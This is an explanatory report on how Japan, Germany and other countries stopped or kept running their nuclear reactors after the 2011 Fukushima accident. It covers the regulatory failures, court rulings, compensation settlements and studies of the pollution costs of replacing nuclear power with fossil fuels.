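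Fukushima Daiichi is a plant of six boiling-water reactors on Japan's Pacific coast, owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three were running when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck on March 11, 2011. They shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel still needs cooling because it keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and diesel generators took over. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high flooded the generators and switchboards, many of them in basements. Without power, operators could not keep the three reactors cool. The fuel melted in all three, and hydrogen from the overheated fuel exploded, wrecking three reactor buildings. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

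The accident was partly due to conditions specific to Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO had cut down a coastal bluff and built the first four reactors only 10 metres above the sea. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and was hit by a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it stood slightly higher than the water and survived. At Tokai-2, the owner had recently raised a wall around the seawater pumps, and two of the plant's three generators kept working. Even at Fukushima Daiichi, one air-cooled generator escaped the flood and supplied enough power to save units 5 and 6.

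The reactor design made the accident worse. The older boiling-water reactors had small containments, in which pressure rose quickly once cooling failed. Japan's pressurised-water reactors mostly had much larger ones, which gave operators more time. But neither type could go without cooling indefinitely, and the same regulator was responsible for checking every plant's defences.

### Regulation as the shared cause

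Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission that interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The commission concluded that the power companies knew more than the agency and had in effect captured it.

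TEPCO originally designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In 2002 it raised the figure to 5.7 metres, using a method from an engineering society whose committee included many utility employees. In 2008 its staff calculated that an earthquake of a kind government seismologists thought possible could cause a tsunami reaching 15.7 metres at the site. TEPCO asked for more study instead of building defences. It gave the nuclear safety agency the 15.7-metre estimate on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

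Other weaknesses affected every plant. Under official guidelines, designers did not have to plan for a long power failure, on the assumption that the lines or generators would soon be repaired. The government left preparations for a core meltdown to the companies. It also had no clear legal power to make existing reactors meet new standards, a practice called backfitting.

*Lessons From Fukushima*, a scholarly comparison, describes "enormous mistrust" around the four main investigations, with each sponsor expecting the others' inquiries to be biased. The investigations disagreed about whether the earthquake itself had damaged unit 1, which matters for the scope of a shutdown because such damage would have cast doubt on earthquake protection at every plant. The Diet commission could not rule out earthquake damage before the water arrived, while the government's inquiry and TEPCO's own blamed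 the tsunami. In 2014 the new regulator also concluded that the tsunami had knocked out unit 1's emergency power. The commission's criticism of the old regulator does not depend on that dispute.

### How the fleet stopped without an order

Japanese law required operators to stop each reactor for inspection after at most 13 months of running. These stops lasted a few months before the accident, but afterward almost none of the reactors that stopped for inspection restarted. According to JAIF's list of outage dates, Tomari-1 stopped in April 2011, Tomari-2 and two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in August, and two more at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in January and March 2012. Some reactors were already idle when the accident happened, including three at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa that had not run since an earthquake in 2007.

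Hamaoka was the only plant the government specifically asked a company to stop. It stands where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone. On May 6, 2011, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked its owner, Chubu Electric, to shut it until the company had built better tsunami defences. Kan cited an official estimate of an 87 per cent chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the area within 30 years. He had no legal power to order the shutdown, but Chubu agreed within three days. Unit 3 was already idle, so Chubu shut down only units 4 and 5.

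At first the government wanted other reactors to restart. In June 2011 the industry minister declared them safe and asked for local support to reopen two at Genkai, in southern Japan, and the town's mayor agreed. On July 6 Kan announced that reactors would first have to pass stress tests, and the mayor withdrew his consent. The same day, the plant's owner admitted that staff had arranged for emails backing the restart, supposedly from members of the public, to be sent during a televised discussion.

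A stress test calculated how far an earthquake or tsunami could exceed a plant's design before the fuel was damaged. Kansai Electric calculated that Ohi-3 and Ohi-4 could survive shaking 1.8 times as strong as their design assumed and a tsunami of 11.4 metres. But it was the old regulator that reviewed the results, and the head of a separate government safety commission said the first stage of the tests was not enough to establish safety.

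Tomari-3, the last reactor running, stopped on May 5, 2012, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time since 1970. Kansai Electric warned of serious power shortages in the coming summer, and the government adopted provisional safety criteria within days of asking for them. After Ohi's mayor and the governor of Fukui Prefecture consented, Prime Minister Yoshihiko Noda approved restarting two reactors at Ohi in June, despite large protests. Both were running by late July. They stopped for inspection in September 2013, and Japan had no nuclear power for the next 23 months.

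### What a reactor needed to restart

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), a commission independent of the industry ministry, replaced the old agency on September 19, 2012. Its new standards took effect in July 2013, 28 months after the accident. Operators had to reconsider the largest earthquake and tsunami their plants might face, add backup power and cooling, and prepare for a meltdown. The law now also allowed the NRA to require existing reactors to meet new standards (backfitting).

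The NRA enforced its new standards even after reactors restarted. The standards give owners five years from approval of a reactor's main construction plan to build a specialised safety facility, from which operators can control the reactor after a terrorist attack. In April 2019 the NRA decided to stop reactors whose owners missed the deadline. Sendai-1, the first reactor to restart under the new standards, had to shut down in March 2020 because its facility was not ready. The facility was ready that November.

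In 2014 the NRA's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, said the agency had found that the Sendai plant met the standards, but he would not call it safe. Government ministers nonetheless cited the NRA's judgment when they asked governors and mayors to consent to restarts. In Niigata, where the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant is located, successive governors wanted the prefecture's own inquiry into the Fukushima accident to come first. The governor did not approve a restart until November 2025.

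Courts could also stop a reactor that had every other approval. In March 2016 a district court halted Takahama-3, which had returned to commercial operation two weeks earlier, and barred the restart of Takahama-4. A higher court reversed the ruling a year later. In December 2017 another court stopped Ikata-3 because of the risk of a huge eruption at Mount Aso, about 130 kilometres away, and lifted its injunction the following September. The judges applied the same standards as the NRA but disagreed on how much remaining risk people had to accept.

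### From Sendai to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

The first two reactors restarted in August and October 2015, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. The table uses JAIF's dates for the return to commercial operation, which follows test running.

| Year | Reactors returned to commercial operation | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sendai-1 and 2 | 2 |
| 2016 | Takahama-3, Ikata-3 | 4 |
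| 2017 | Takahama-4 | 5 |
| 2018 | Ohi-3 and 4, Genkai-3 and 4 | 9 |
| 2021 | Mihama-3 | 10 |
| 2023 | Takahama-1 and 2 | 12 |
| 2024 | Onagawa-2 | 13 |
| 2025 | Shimane-2 | 14 |
| 2026 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa-6 | 15 |

The first 12 reactors to return were all pressurised-water reactors. No boiling-water reactor, the type that failed at Fukushima, returned until December 2024. The new standards covered both types but required more of boiling-water reactors before they could start, including filtered vents to relieve pressure in an accident. Although the halt had covered the whole class, the order in which reactors returned depended partly on their design.

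Political pressure did little to speed up the restarts. According to the World Nuclear Association, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fuel prices, Japan's prime minister set targets of having nine reactors online by winter 2022 and another seven by summer 2023, but Japan missed them.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had the most difficult return. The NRA cleared units 6 and 7 in 2017 but later barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of flaws in its antiterrorism measures, according to Adnkronos' *(Update) Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*. Late safety upgrades also delayed the return, according to Nuclear Engineering International. TEPCO began restarting unit 6 on January 21, 2026, but had to stop within hours because of a control-rod fault (Dalton, 2026, *Japan’s Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*). The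 unit returned to commercial operation on April 16, the first TEPCO reactor to do so since the accident.

TEPCO expected to restart unit 7 of the Kashiwazaki Kariwa plant by 2030 and might retire units 1 and 2, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6* (2026). In November, TEPCO announced that a construction problem would delay the plant's second restart, according to Paraskova's *Japan’s Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (2026).

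The 21 power reactors retired since the accident include the six at Fukushima Daiichi and four at nearby Fukushima Daini. Nine of the other 11 produced less than 600 megawatts each, which made it harder for their owners to recover the cost of upgrades. Of the 18 idle reactors, the NRA has approved three and refused one, and four are still under review. Chubu has withdrawn its applications for two at Hamaoka, and the owners of the remaining eight never applied.

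### Did weak regulation justify stopping every reactor?

If the shared cause had been low ground or an old containment, Japan could have stopped only the plants with that weakness. Weak regulation made a narrow halt harder, because someone had to judge which reactors were safe. In 2011 that was the job of the agency whose judgment had just failed, and a reactor's existing approval was poor evidence of its safety.

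The NRA's reviews support this view. Engineers measure ground shaking in gals, a unit of acceleration; gravity is about 980 gals. Under the new standards, the strongest shaking that each plant had to withstand rose from 540 to 620 gals at Sendai, from 700 to 856 at Ohi and from 580 to 1,000 at Onagawa. The plants belong to different companies in different regions, so the problem of assumptions that were too low by the new standards extended well beyond TEPCO. This does not mean that any of the plants would have failed, and Onagawa had already survived severe shaking in the 2011 earthquake.

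The timing of the halt fits this justification less well. If nobody could trust the approvals, the danger was greatest straight after the accident, yet Tomari-3 kept running for almost 14 months. It stopped only when its scheduled inspection was due, whereas Germany ordered its oldest reactors offline within days. The old agency did order emergency measures in March 2011, such as mobile generators and pumps, which reduced the danger from another long power failure. Those measures made it more reasonable to let reactors run until their next inspection, but they also weakened the case for keeping all the reactors shut afterwards.

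Halting every reactor until the new standards existed is defensible, because before then a safe plant had no credible test to pass. Once the standards took effect in July 2013, the NRA could examine each reactor individually, so the shared cause no longer justified treating them all alike. The remaining question was how long those reviews should take.

### Did the halt outlast the safety question?

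For the 15 reactors that have returned to service, JAIF's dates give a median of two years in the NRA's main safety review and a median of another 18 months from approval to commercial operation. In total, the reactors spent about 44 years in review and nearly 48 years waiting after approval, so more than half of the delay after they applied appears to have come after the main safety review.

Safety work still took up much of that second period, because owners had to finish the upgrades and pass inspections after the main approval. Takahama-1 and 2 received approval in 2016 but did not restart until 2023, shortly after their specialised safety facilities were ready. Together with Mihama-3, Onagawa-2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa-6, they account for over two-thirds of the waiting time after approval. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the NRA had found a new reason to distrust the operator.

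The delay was more clearly excessive when a reactor was ready to run and a court or local government kept it shut. Injunctions kept Takahama and Ikata offline for months, and courts later rejected them. Local consent is harder to judge, because residents would bear the consequences of an accident and had good reason to doubt official assurances. Waiting also cost money, because utilities burned more imported fuel. On balance, the delay was excessive for some reactors and some periods, but not for the halt as a whole. The owners of eight reactors never applied to the NRA for a safety review.

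Long reviews were not always sound, either. Chubu applied to restart Hamaoka-4 in 2014 and Hamaoka-3 in 2015. In January 2026 it admitted that it might have chosen earthquake data to suit itself. It had told the NRA that it generated 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. But employees chose the wave they wanted and then picked 19 others to make it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). A committee of outside lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

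In July the NRA announced that Chubu had tried to hide data even after the investigation began, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). Chubu withdrew both applications in September, and its president and chairman resigned. According to 张's Chinese news report *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026), NRA staff have put the case in the most serious of four categories, and a penalty is expected by the end of 2026.

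The falsification began by 2012, before the NRA's standards took effect, and senior managers dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Kan had singled out the same plant, Hamaoka, for its earthquake risk. Employees had felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart, so the long shutdown gave the company a motive to deceive the regulator that could end the halt.

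## Germany and other countries after Fukushima

In March 2011, governments outside Japan had to decide whether their own reactors were safe to run before they knew exactly what had failed at Fukushima Daiichi. Within a week, Germany ordered its seven oldest reactors off the grid. The United States and France kept theirs running while regulators reviewed them, and Switzerland made operators prove that each plant could survive rare floods and earthquakes. China stopped approving new plants but kept its existing ones running.

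### Germany's seven oldest reactors

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power before the accident. A 2002 law limited how much electricity each reactor could still produce, based on a working life of 32 years, and let owners transfer unused allowances to newer reactors. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition raised these allowances, giving the country's 17 reactors an average of 12 more years. The extension had been in force for three months when the tsunami struck.

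On March 14, 2011, Merkel declared a three-month moratorium on the extension while experts reviewed every plant. Officials then realised that this would stop only Neckarwestheim 1, because the other reactors had not used up their 2002 electricity allowances. The next day the government announced a different measure, under which it would temporarily shut down, on safety grounds, the seven reactors that had started up by 1980.

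Gerald Hennenhöfer, who ran the environment ministry's nuclear safety department, had proposed both the group and the legal basis. He explained the choice to an inquiry by the state parliament of Hesse (Hessischer Landtag, *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1*, 2016). He testified that the ministry did not know what had happened in Japan and could not rule out that engineers everywhere were calculating earthquake resistance wrongly. He thought this was reason enough to stop the plants designed in the 1970s, but only during the review. Norbert Röttgen, the environment minister, added that the safety assumptions behind older plants were more likely to be out of date. Merkel also pointed out that the 2010 law had already treated the older reactors as a separate group, with a shorter extension.

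Hennenhöfer reasoned like the European regulator that grounded the 737 MAX because it could not rule out that the two crashes shared a cause. But an error in earthquake calculations could have affected newer reactors too. Age was a rough proxy for a thinner safety margin, and the ministry picked the seven plants without first comparing all 17.

The orders took only five running reactors off the grid, between March 16 and 18. Biblis B was already down for maintenance, and Brunsbüttel had been idle since 2007. Krümmel dated from 1984 and did not meet the age criterion, though people often count it as an eighth reactor in the moratorium. It had hardly run since 2007 and stayed off.

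### An order that required a danger

The government relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the supervising authority act against any condition that breaks the law or a plant's licence, or that could endanger life, health or property through radiation. The authority can order a temporary shutdown, but it can order a permanent one only if the plant has no valid licence. The German states issued the orders because they supervise reactors on behalf of the federal government.

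All the plants had licences and nobody had alleged a breach, so danger was the only possible legal ground for shutting them down. Lawyers disagreed about whether a suspected danger was enough, and whether it had to rest on new facts or could rest on a new assessment of old ones, according to *Anordnung der vorübergehenden und endgültigen Einstellung des Betriebs von Kernkraftwerken* (2011), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the federal parliament's research service. Either way, the authority had to examine each plant individually and carried the burden of proof. Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement, thought the shutdown orders were probably unlawful because nobody had assessed any of the seven plants individually.

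Guntram Finke, who headed Hesse's nuclear department, concluded by March 14 that a safety review of the two Biblis reactors was essential but that nothing known about Fukushima required shutting them down. Hesse ordered the shutdown anyway because its ministers believed that the federal government had already decided. The federal government later denied that it had taken over responsibility for the decision, so each government could say that the other had judged the plants dangerous.

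### What the two commissions concluded

The Reactor Safety Commission, an expert panel that advises the environment ministry, reviewed all 17 plants in two months. It found them better protected than Fukushima Daiichi against flooding and loss of power, according to the Federal Environment Ministry (2012). The operators carried out the checks, and the commission assessed the results using documents held by regulators and expert organisations. This was enough to compare the plants with Fukushima without a fresh inspection.

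The results did not clearly support the age criterion. The commission found no consistent relationship between a plant's robustness and its age or design, partly because owners had added emergency systems to older reactors. Aircraft crashes were an exception, because four of the seven oldest units (Biblis A and B, Brunsbüttel and Philippsburg 1) had not been shown to withstand the crash of even a small aircraft. German regulators had known about this weakness for years, and it had nothing to do with the accident in Japan.

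The commission made no specific recommendation on whether to close the seven reactors permanently, according to the Umweltbundesamt's *RSK publishes safety review report*. When Röttgen presented the findings in May, he said there was no indication that Germany needed to give up nuclear power immediately, but he still wanted to phase it out as quickly as was sensible, according to World Nuclear News' *British, Finnish and German nuclear safety reports*.

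Merkel had also appointed an Ethics Commission, whose members included academics and bishops, according to DW. Its report, *Germany's Energy Transition* (2011), accepted that the risks of German reactors were the same after the accident, but that people saw them differently because a meltdown in a technically advanced country was no longer hypothetical.

The members disagreed about how to judge such a risk. Some thought the harm from a nuclear accident had no clear limit in space or time, so nobody could properly weigh it against the harm from other sources of energy. Others thought one should compare the risks and benefits of every source, including nuclear power. Both groups believed that Germany could replace its reactors with less risky sources within a decade, so the commission could still agree to recommend completing the phase-out in that time and not restarting the reactors that were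 already off.

For members who wanted to compare risks, the recommendation depended on what would replace nuclear power, because switching to renewable energy could lower the overall risk while switching to coal could raise it. Later estimates attribute much of the phase-out's cost to air pollution from fossil fuels.

### The phase-out law and the last closures

Parliament passed the Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act by 513 votes to 79, and it took effect on August 6, 2011. The law cancelled the 2010 extension and, for the first time, set fixed closing dates. The seven oldest reactors and Krümmel lost their right to produce power that day, and the other nine were to close in stages between 2015 and 2022.

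Germany kept to its closing dates until Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022. The government then let the last three reactors, Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2, run through the winter. They closed on April 15, 2023.

### What the courts decided about Biblis

RWE, the owner of Biblis, was the only operator to challenge the moratorium order in court at the time. On February 27, 2013, Hesse's Higher Administrative Court ruled the Biblis orders unlawful on two grounds, each sufficient on its own. First, the state had not given RWE a proper hearing. Second, it had not met the conditions of section 19(3), had not exercised its discretion properly and had chosen a disproportionate measure.

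The Federal Administrative Court dismissed Hesse's appeal, and World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* quotes it as calling the missing hearing "a substantial procedural error". This error settled the case, so the court did not need to decide whether a suspected danger could justify stopping a reactor. The state court's ruling on that point stood, but without the higher court's endorsement.

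The rulings helped RWE seek damages, but neither court found that Biblis was safe or ordered it to restart. The three-month orders had expired in June 2011, and the phase-out law had since closed both reactors for good. Two other operators, E.ON and EnBW, also claimed damages for the moratorium, but regional courts rejected their claims in 2016 because the companies had not contested the orders when they received them.

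### What the Constitutional Court decided about the phase-out

E.ON, RWE, the Swedish state company Vattenfall and the operator of the Krümmel nuclear plant challenged the phase-out law as a violation of their property rights. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* upheld most of the law. It ruled that parliament could speed up the phase-out after Fukushima "even without any new findings as to dangers".

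The court reasoned that whether a society should accept a small chance of enormous harm is largely a political question, so elected bodies may respond to an event that changes only public awareness of a risk. It added that a serious interference with rights must still rest on weighty public interests and a realistic assessment of the danger. Here, closing the plants 12 years earlier than planned would remove 12 years of a known risk, even though nobody had found that the risk had grown.

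The section 19(3) orders had required a danger at each plant, but the law could rest on parliament's changed view of what was acceptable. Parliament could therefore lawfully close many of the reactors that the states had tried to stop on much weaker legal grounds.

The companies received no compensation for the electricity they could no longer produce because parliament had cancelled the 2010 extension. The court regarded the extension as a political gift that had lasted only a few months. But it found that the state owed them some form of settlement for two narrower losses:

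- RWE and Vattenfall could not use all their electricity allowances from 2002 before the new closing dates, whereas E.ON and EnBW could. The unusable amount was equal to about eight and a half years of one reactor's output.
- Some owners had invested in their plants because of the extension. The court protected investments made between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for it, and March 16, 2011, when the ministry gave notice of the moratorium.

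Krümmel accounted for most of Vattenfall's loss, and the court found no good reason for closing it with the oldest reactors. It had run for only 27 years and was newer than Grafenrheinfeld, which the law allowed to run until 2015. Krümmel belonged to the same line of boiling-water reactors as several of the reactors closed with it, and that line had a statistically higher number of reportable incidents, but the court held that this did not justify closing it so early without specific findings about the plant. Parliament could close every reactor over time, but it had to justify closing one among the first when that cost its owner so much more.

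The court let the closing dates stand and gave parliament until June 2018 to correct the law, without setting an amount of compensation. Parliament passed an amendment that July, but it was to take effect only once the European Commission had approved it or formally confirmed that it didn't need approval. The Commission did neither, and in 2020 the court ruled that the amendment had never entered into force and that parliament still had to act (Federal Constitutional Court, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020). The court also found that the amendment would not have solved the problem, because it required companies to try to sell their unused allowances first, on terms they could not know in advance.

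In March 2021 the government and the four companies settled for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. The companies dropped their remaining claims over the phase-out, including Vattenfall's international arbitration case. About 95 per cent of the money went to Vattenfall and RWE, the two companies with unusable allowances, so most of it was compensation for how parliament had scheduled the closures.

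### Considered judgment or political reaction?

Supporters of the German decision can point out that the country had argued about nuclear power for decades and had already decided in 2002 to phase it out. On this view, the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes was the departure from policy, and Fukushima led the government to abandon it. People can also reasonably change their minds about a risk without learning that it is larger. The meltdown in Japan, a country with high technical standards, gave Germans a reason to put less trust in calculations of very small probabilities.

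Critics can point to the order of events. Röttgen said on March 14 that he did not expect the reactors covered by the moratorium to return to the grid, three days before his ministry commissioned the safety review. The same government had extended the reactors' operating lives a few months earlier. Baden-Württemberg was to hold a state election on March 27. Leaked minutes of a meeting with industry leaders quoted the economics minister, Rainer Brüderle, as linking the moratorium to the election. Brüderle said the minutes misquoted him.

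Both readings are partly right, because Germany made two decisions. One was whether to use nuclear power at all, which is a question about values as well as engineering. Parliament decided this openly and with broad support, after two commissions had reported. The other was which reactors to stop in March 2011. That choice was supposed to be based on safety, but the government made it in a few days without evidence about the individual plants. A short precautionary halt was defensible while so little was known, but by May the experts had found no urgent reason to keep those particular reactors closed, and the reactors stayed closed because of the phase-out policy.

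### The United States: orders without a shutdown

The United States had 104 reactors in March 2011. Twenty-three of them had the Mark I containment, the small type used in most of Fukushima Daiichi's units, so the case for a halt based on design was stronger there than in Germany. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) nevertheless let all the plants keep running and set up a task force. In July the task force reported that continued operation posed no imminent risk, but it made 12 safety recommendations.

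The NRC issued three orders on March 12, 2012, and gave plants until the end of 2016 at the latest to comply:

- Every plant had to have equipment and plans for cooling its fuel if it lost power for a long time, including when all its reactors were in trouble at once.
- Every plant had to install reliable water-level gauges in its spent-fuel pools.
- The 31 boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments had to have vents that would work in an accident.

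The NRC thus used design to decide which plants needed vents, but not which had to shut down. It also asked all plants to recalculate their earthquake and flood hazards. This was a proportionate response if the task force was right that the risk was low for the time being. But the plants ran for years before all the equipment was in place. In 2019 a divided commission dropped a proposed requirement that all plants protect that equipment against the recalculated hazards, choosing instead to deal with plants case by case.

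### France and the European stress tests

France had 58 reactors, all of them pressurised-water designs owned by one company, EDF. Halting every reactor of that type could have cut off most of the country's electricity. In January 2012 the French regulator, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), reported that no plant needed to shut down immediately, but that all of them had to become more robust to continue operating. That June it ordered EDF to build a "hardened core" at each plant, a set of emergency equipment able to survive events more extreme than the plant was originally designed for. EDF also created a national team that could bring pumps and generators to a damaged plant within 24 hours.

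In 2020 the French government closed the country's oldest nuclear plant, Fessenheim, which had started up in 1977, to fulfil a political promise to rely less on nuclear power. ASN had allowed the plant to keep running if EDF made improvements, including a thicker concrete base under the reactors. The government agreed to compensate EDF for the closure.

In March 2011, EU leaders asked for "stress tests" of all EU reactors. The tests covered extreme natural events, the loss of power and cooling, and the handling of a severe accident. National regulators checked the operators' results, and teams from other countries reviewed them between January and April 2012, according to a Commission document in the records of the Austrian Parliament. Germany's nuclear waste agency, BASE, describes the stress tests as the first joint review of all European plants at EU level.

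The European Commission reported in October 2012 that national regulators had found no technical reason to close any reactor, although nearly all of them needed improvements. It estimated that the improvements would cost €10 billion to €25 billion. The EU could not order closures, so the stress tests could only put pressure on national regulators. The tests did not cover terrorist attacks, which governments reviewed separately, and they gave less attention to aircraft crashes, the clearest weakness of Germany's older plants, than to earthquakes and floods.

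Closing its own reactors did not protect Germany from accidents just across the border. The state of Baden-Württemberg borders France and Switzerland, and its environment ministry published a study of the nearest foreign plants, *Analyse der Ergebnisse des EU-Stresstest der Kernkraftwerke Fessenheim und Beznau* (Brettner, Pistner and Kurth, 2012). The Constitutional Court acknowledged the remaining risk from foreign plants but held that Germany could still reduce the risk at home.

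### Switzerland's test of each site

Three days after the tsunami, Switzerland's energy minister suspended the applications to build new reactors, but the country's five existing reactors kept running. The Swiss regulator, ENSI, gave operators a few months to prove that their plants could survive a flood expected only once in 10,000 years, and until March 2012 to prove the same for an earthquake. A plant that failed would have to shut down until its owner corrected the problem.

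This came closest to testing for the failure at Fukushima Daiichi, where the defences were too low for the site. It led the owner of the Mühleberg plant to act before the deadline. The owner worried that flood debris could block the plant's supply of cooling water, so it stopped the reactor in June 2011, built another intake and restarted the reactor that September.

The Swiss safety test also allowed a reactor to keep running that an age limit could have closed. Beznau 1 started up in 1969, so it was older than any reactor that Germany stopped. ENSI (2012), the Swiss nuclear regulator, accepted the owner's proof that the Beznau plant could withstand a 10,000-year earthquake, both alone and combined with flooding. In 2016 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to close every reactor after 45 years. The next year they approved a ban on new plants, and in 2025 the government proposed lifting it.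 Mühleberg's owner closed the plant in 2019 because further investment no longer made business sense.

### China's pause on new approvals

China had 13 reactors in operation and more than 25 under construction. On March 16, 2011, its cabinet, the State Council, suspended approvals of new plants, including projects that had begun preliminary work, until it had a national safety plan. It ordered inspections of the existing plants, which kept running. Builders could continue approved projects that met safety standards.

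China's pause on approving new nuclear plants lasted 19 months. When the State Council ended it in October 2012, it limited new plants to a small number of coastal sites until 2015 and required them to meet the latest generation of safety standards. The pause did not reduce the danger from plants already running, but it caused little disruption because it did not take away any electricity that people were using. It also let the government change a plant's design or location before construction began.

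### The criteria compared

A government can apply age as a criterion for closing reactors in a day. A site's exposure to floods and earthquakes is a better guide to the danger revealed at Fukushima, but regulators need months to assess it and must decide whether to let the plants run in the meantime. Switzerland, the United States and France let them run.

| Country or group | Criterion | Legal basis | Outcome |
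|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, March 2011 | Age: in operation by 1980 | State orders under section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act | Five running reactors stopped and never returned; courts found the Biblis orders unlawful |
| Germany, August 2011 | All reactors, with closing dates set mainly by age; Krümmel an exception | Act of parliament | Eight closed at once and the last three in April 2023; about €2.43 billion in compensation |
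| United States | None for stopping; containment design for vents | NRC orders to licence holders | All plants kept running and added equipment |
| France | None | Orders by the nuclear regulator | No immediate shutdowns; Fessenheim closed in 2020 for political reasons |
| European Union | None; common tests of site hazards, power loss and accident management | Request by EU leaders, carried out by national regulators | No closures on technical grounds; improvements at nearly every plant |
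| Switzerland | Site hazard: a 10,000-year flood or earthquake | Orders by the nuclear regulator | Plants passed; Mühleberg stopped for three months for flood protection |
| China | Stage of development: plants without approval | State Council decision | Approvals resumed after 19 months, with limits on location and design |

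## Costs and substitutes when reactors or air travel stop

When Germany and Japan stopped their reactors, power companies burned more fossil fuel to keep supplying homes and factories, which added to air pollution. In Japan, higher bills also led some households to use less heating. Researchers have tried to measure such substitution effects for several reactor shutdowns and for the drop in flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

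To measure a substitution effect, researchers first estimate what would have happened without the halt. They compare that estimate with what did happen to find how much use moved to each substitute and how much people gave up. They multiply each amount by its harm per unit and add the results to get the harm the halt caused, then subtract the harm it prevented to get the net effect. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt, so most disputes are about that estimate and the harm prevented.

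### Coal and birth weight in the Tennessee Valley

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company in the south-eastern United States, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants in 1985 and kept them closed for several years. Severnini (2014), in *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, studied how this affected newborn babies. Coal plants replaced almost all of the lost output, according to climatechange.ie, but some increased production far more than others. The Paradise plant supplied almost a quarter of the extra coal power, and particle pollution around it rose by 27 per cent in the 18 months after the shutdown.

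Average birth weight in the most affected places fell by about 134 grams, Energy Daily reports. Babies born near power plants whose output had not changed showed no such drop, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*. This makes a region-wide cause, such as a weak economy, less likely. The people harmed lived near coal plants, not near the reactors the shutdown was meant to make safer. The result does not show whether the shutdown did more harm than good, because that also depends on how dangerous the reactors were.

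### What replaced Germany's reactors

Germany had more substitutes, including imports and a fast-growing supply of wind and solar power. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly data from 2010 to 2017 to build a machine-learning model that predicted each German power plant's output from demand, fuel costs and other conditions. They ran the model with and without the reactor closures, assuming at first that the closures did not affect how much renewable power Germany built.

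On average, the closures cut nuclear output by 53.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, net imports 10.2, gas 8.3 and lignite, or brown coal, 6.1. Wholesale power prices were 3.9 per cent higher than they would have been, and the power sector's carbon dioxide emissions were 13 per cent higher, an extra 36.3 million tonnes a year.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated from plants' reported emissions that the extra air pollution killed about 1,140 people a year. A second method, based on pollution monitors near the plants, gave 493. They preferred the first because it covered more pollutants and used better modelling of how pollution spreads. They put the total cost at $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was the value they placed on the lives lost.

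These estimates later fell. Jarvis (2020), *Studies in Empirical Policy Evaluation*, is a dissertation that includes a revised version of the work. The revision uses data up to 2019, and in it the phase-out speeds up investment in wind and solar. It estimates about 700 deaths a year and a cost of around €3 billion, with a range of €1.4 billion to €8.7 billion under other assumptions. The published article, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

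Much of the fall in cost came from valuing each life at €2.56 million in the dissertation's main estimate instead of $7.9 million. The dissertation also left out €1.1 billion of climate damage because the EU caps total emissions from power plants, so extra emissions in Germany should force cuts elsewhere. Neither change affects the number of deaths, which fell mainly because the revised version assumed a cleaner substitute.

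### How the death toll depends on the substitute

In the working paper's figures, the number of deaths depends heavily on which fuel replaces nuclear power. The paper attributes 905 deaths a year to the extra 28.5 TWh from hard coal, or about 32 per TWh, and 73 to the 8.3 TWh from gas, or about 9 per TWh. The table applies those rates to the 53.2 TWh of lost nuclear power.

| What replaces the nuclear power | Extra deaths a year from air pollution in Germany |
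|---|---|
| Hard coal only | About 1,690 |
| The mix estimated in the working paper | About 1,140 |
| Half hard coal, half wind and solar | About 845 |
| Gas only | About 470 |
| Wind and solar only | None |

If 15 TWh of wind and solar, the average amount the dissertation assumes, replaced hard coal in the estimated mix, the death toll would fall to about 670. That is close to the dissertation's 700, but partly by luck, because the two versions cover different years and the later one counts only deaths from coal.

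The estimated mix also includes 10.2 TWh of imports, which add no deaths to the estimate because Jarvis and colleagues counted pollution only from German plants. If neighbouring countries had generated that power from hard coal, with the same harm per unit, the toll would rise to about 1,470. Vargas Aranda, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-border impacts of nuclear phase-out policies on the European power system*, question how well purely national plans work, economically or environmentally.

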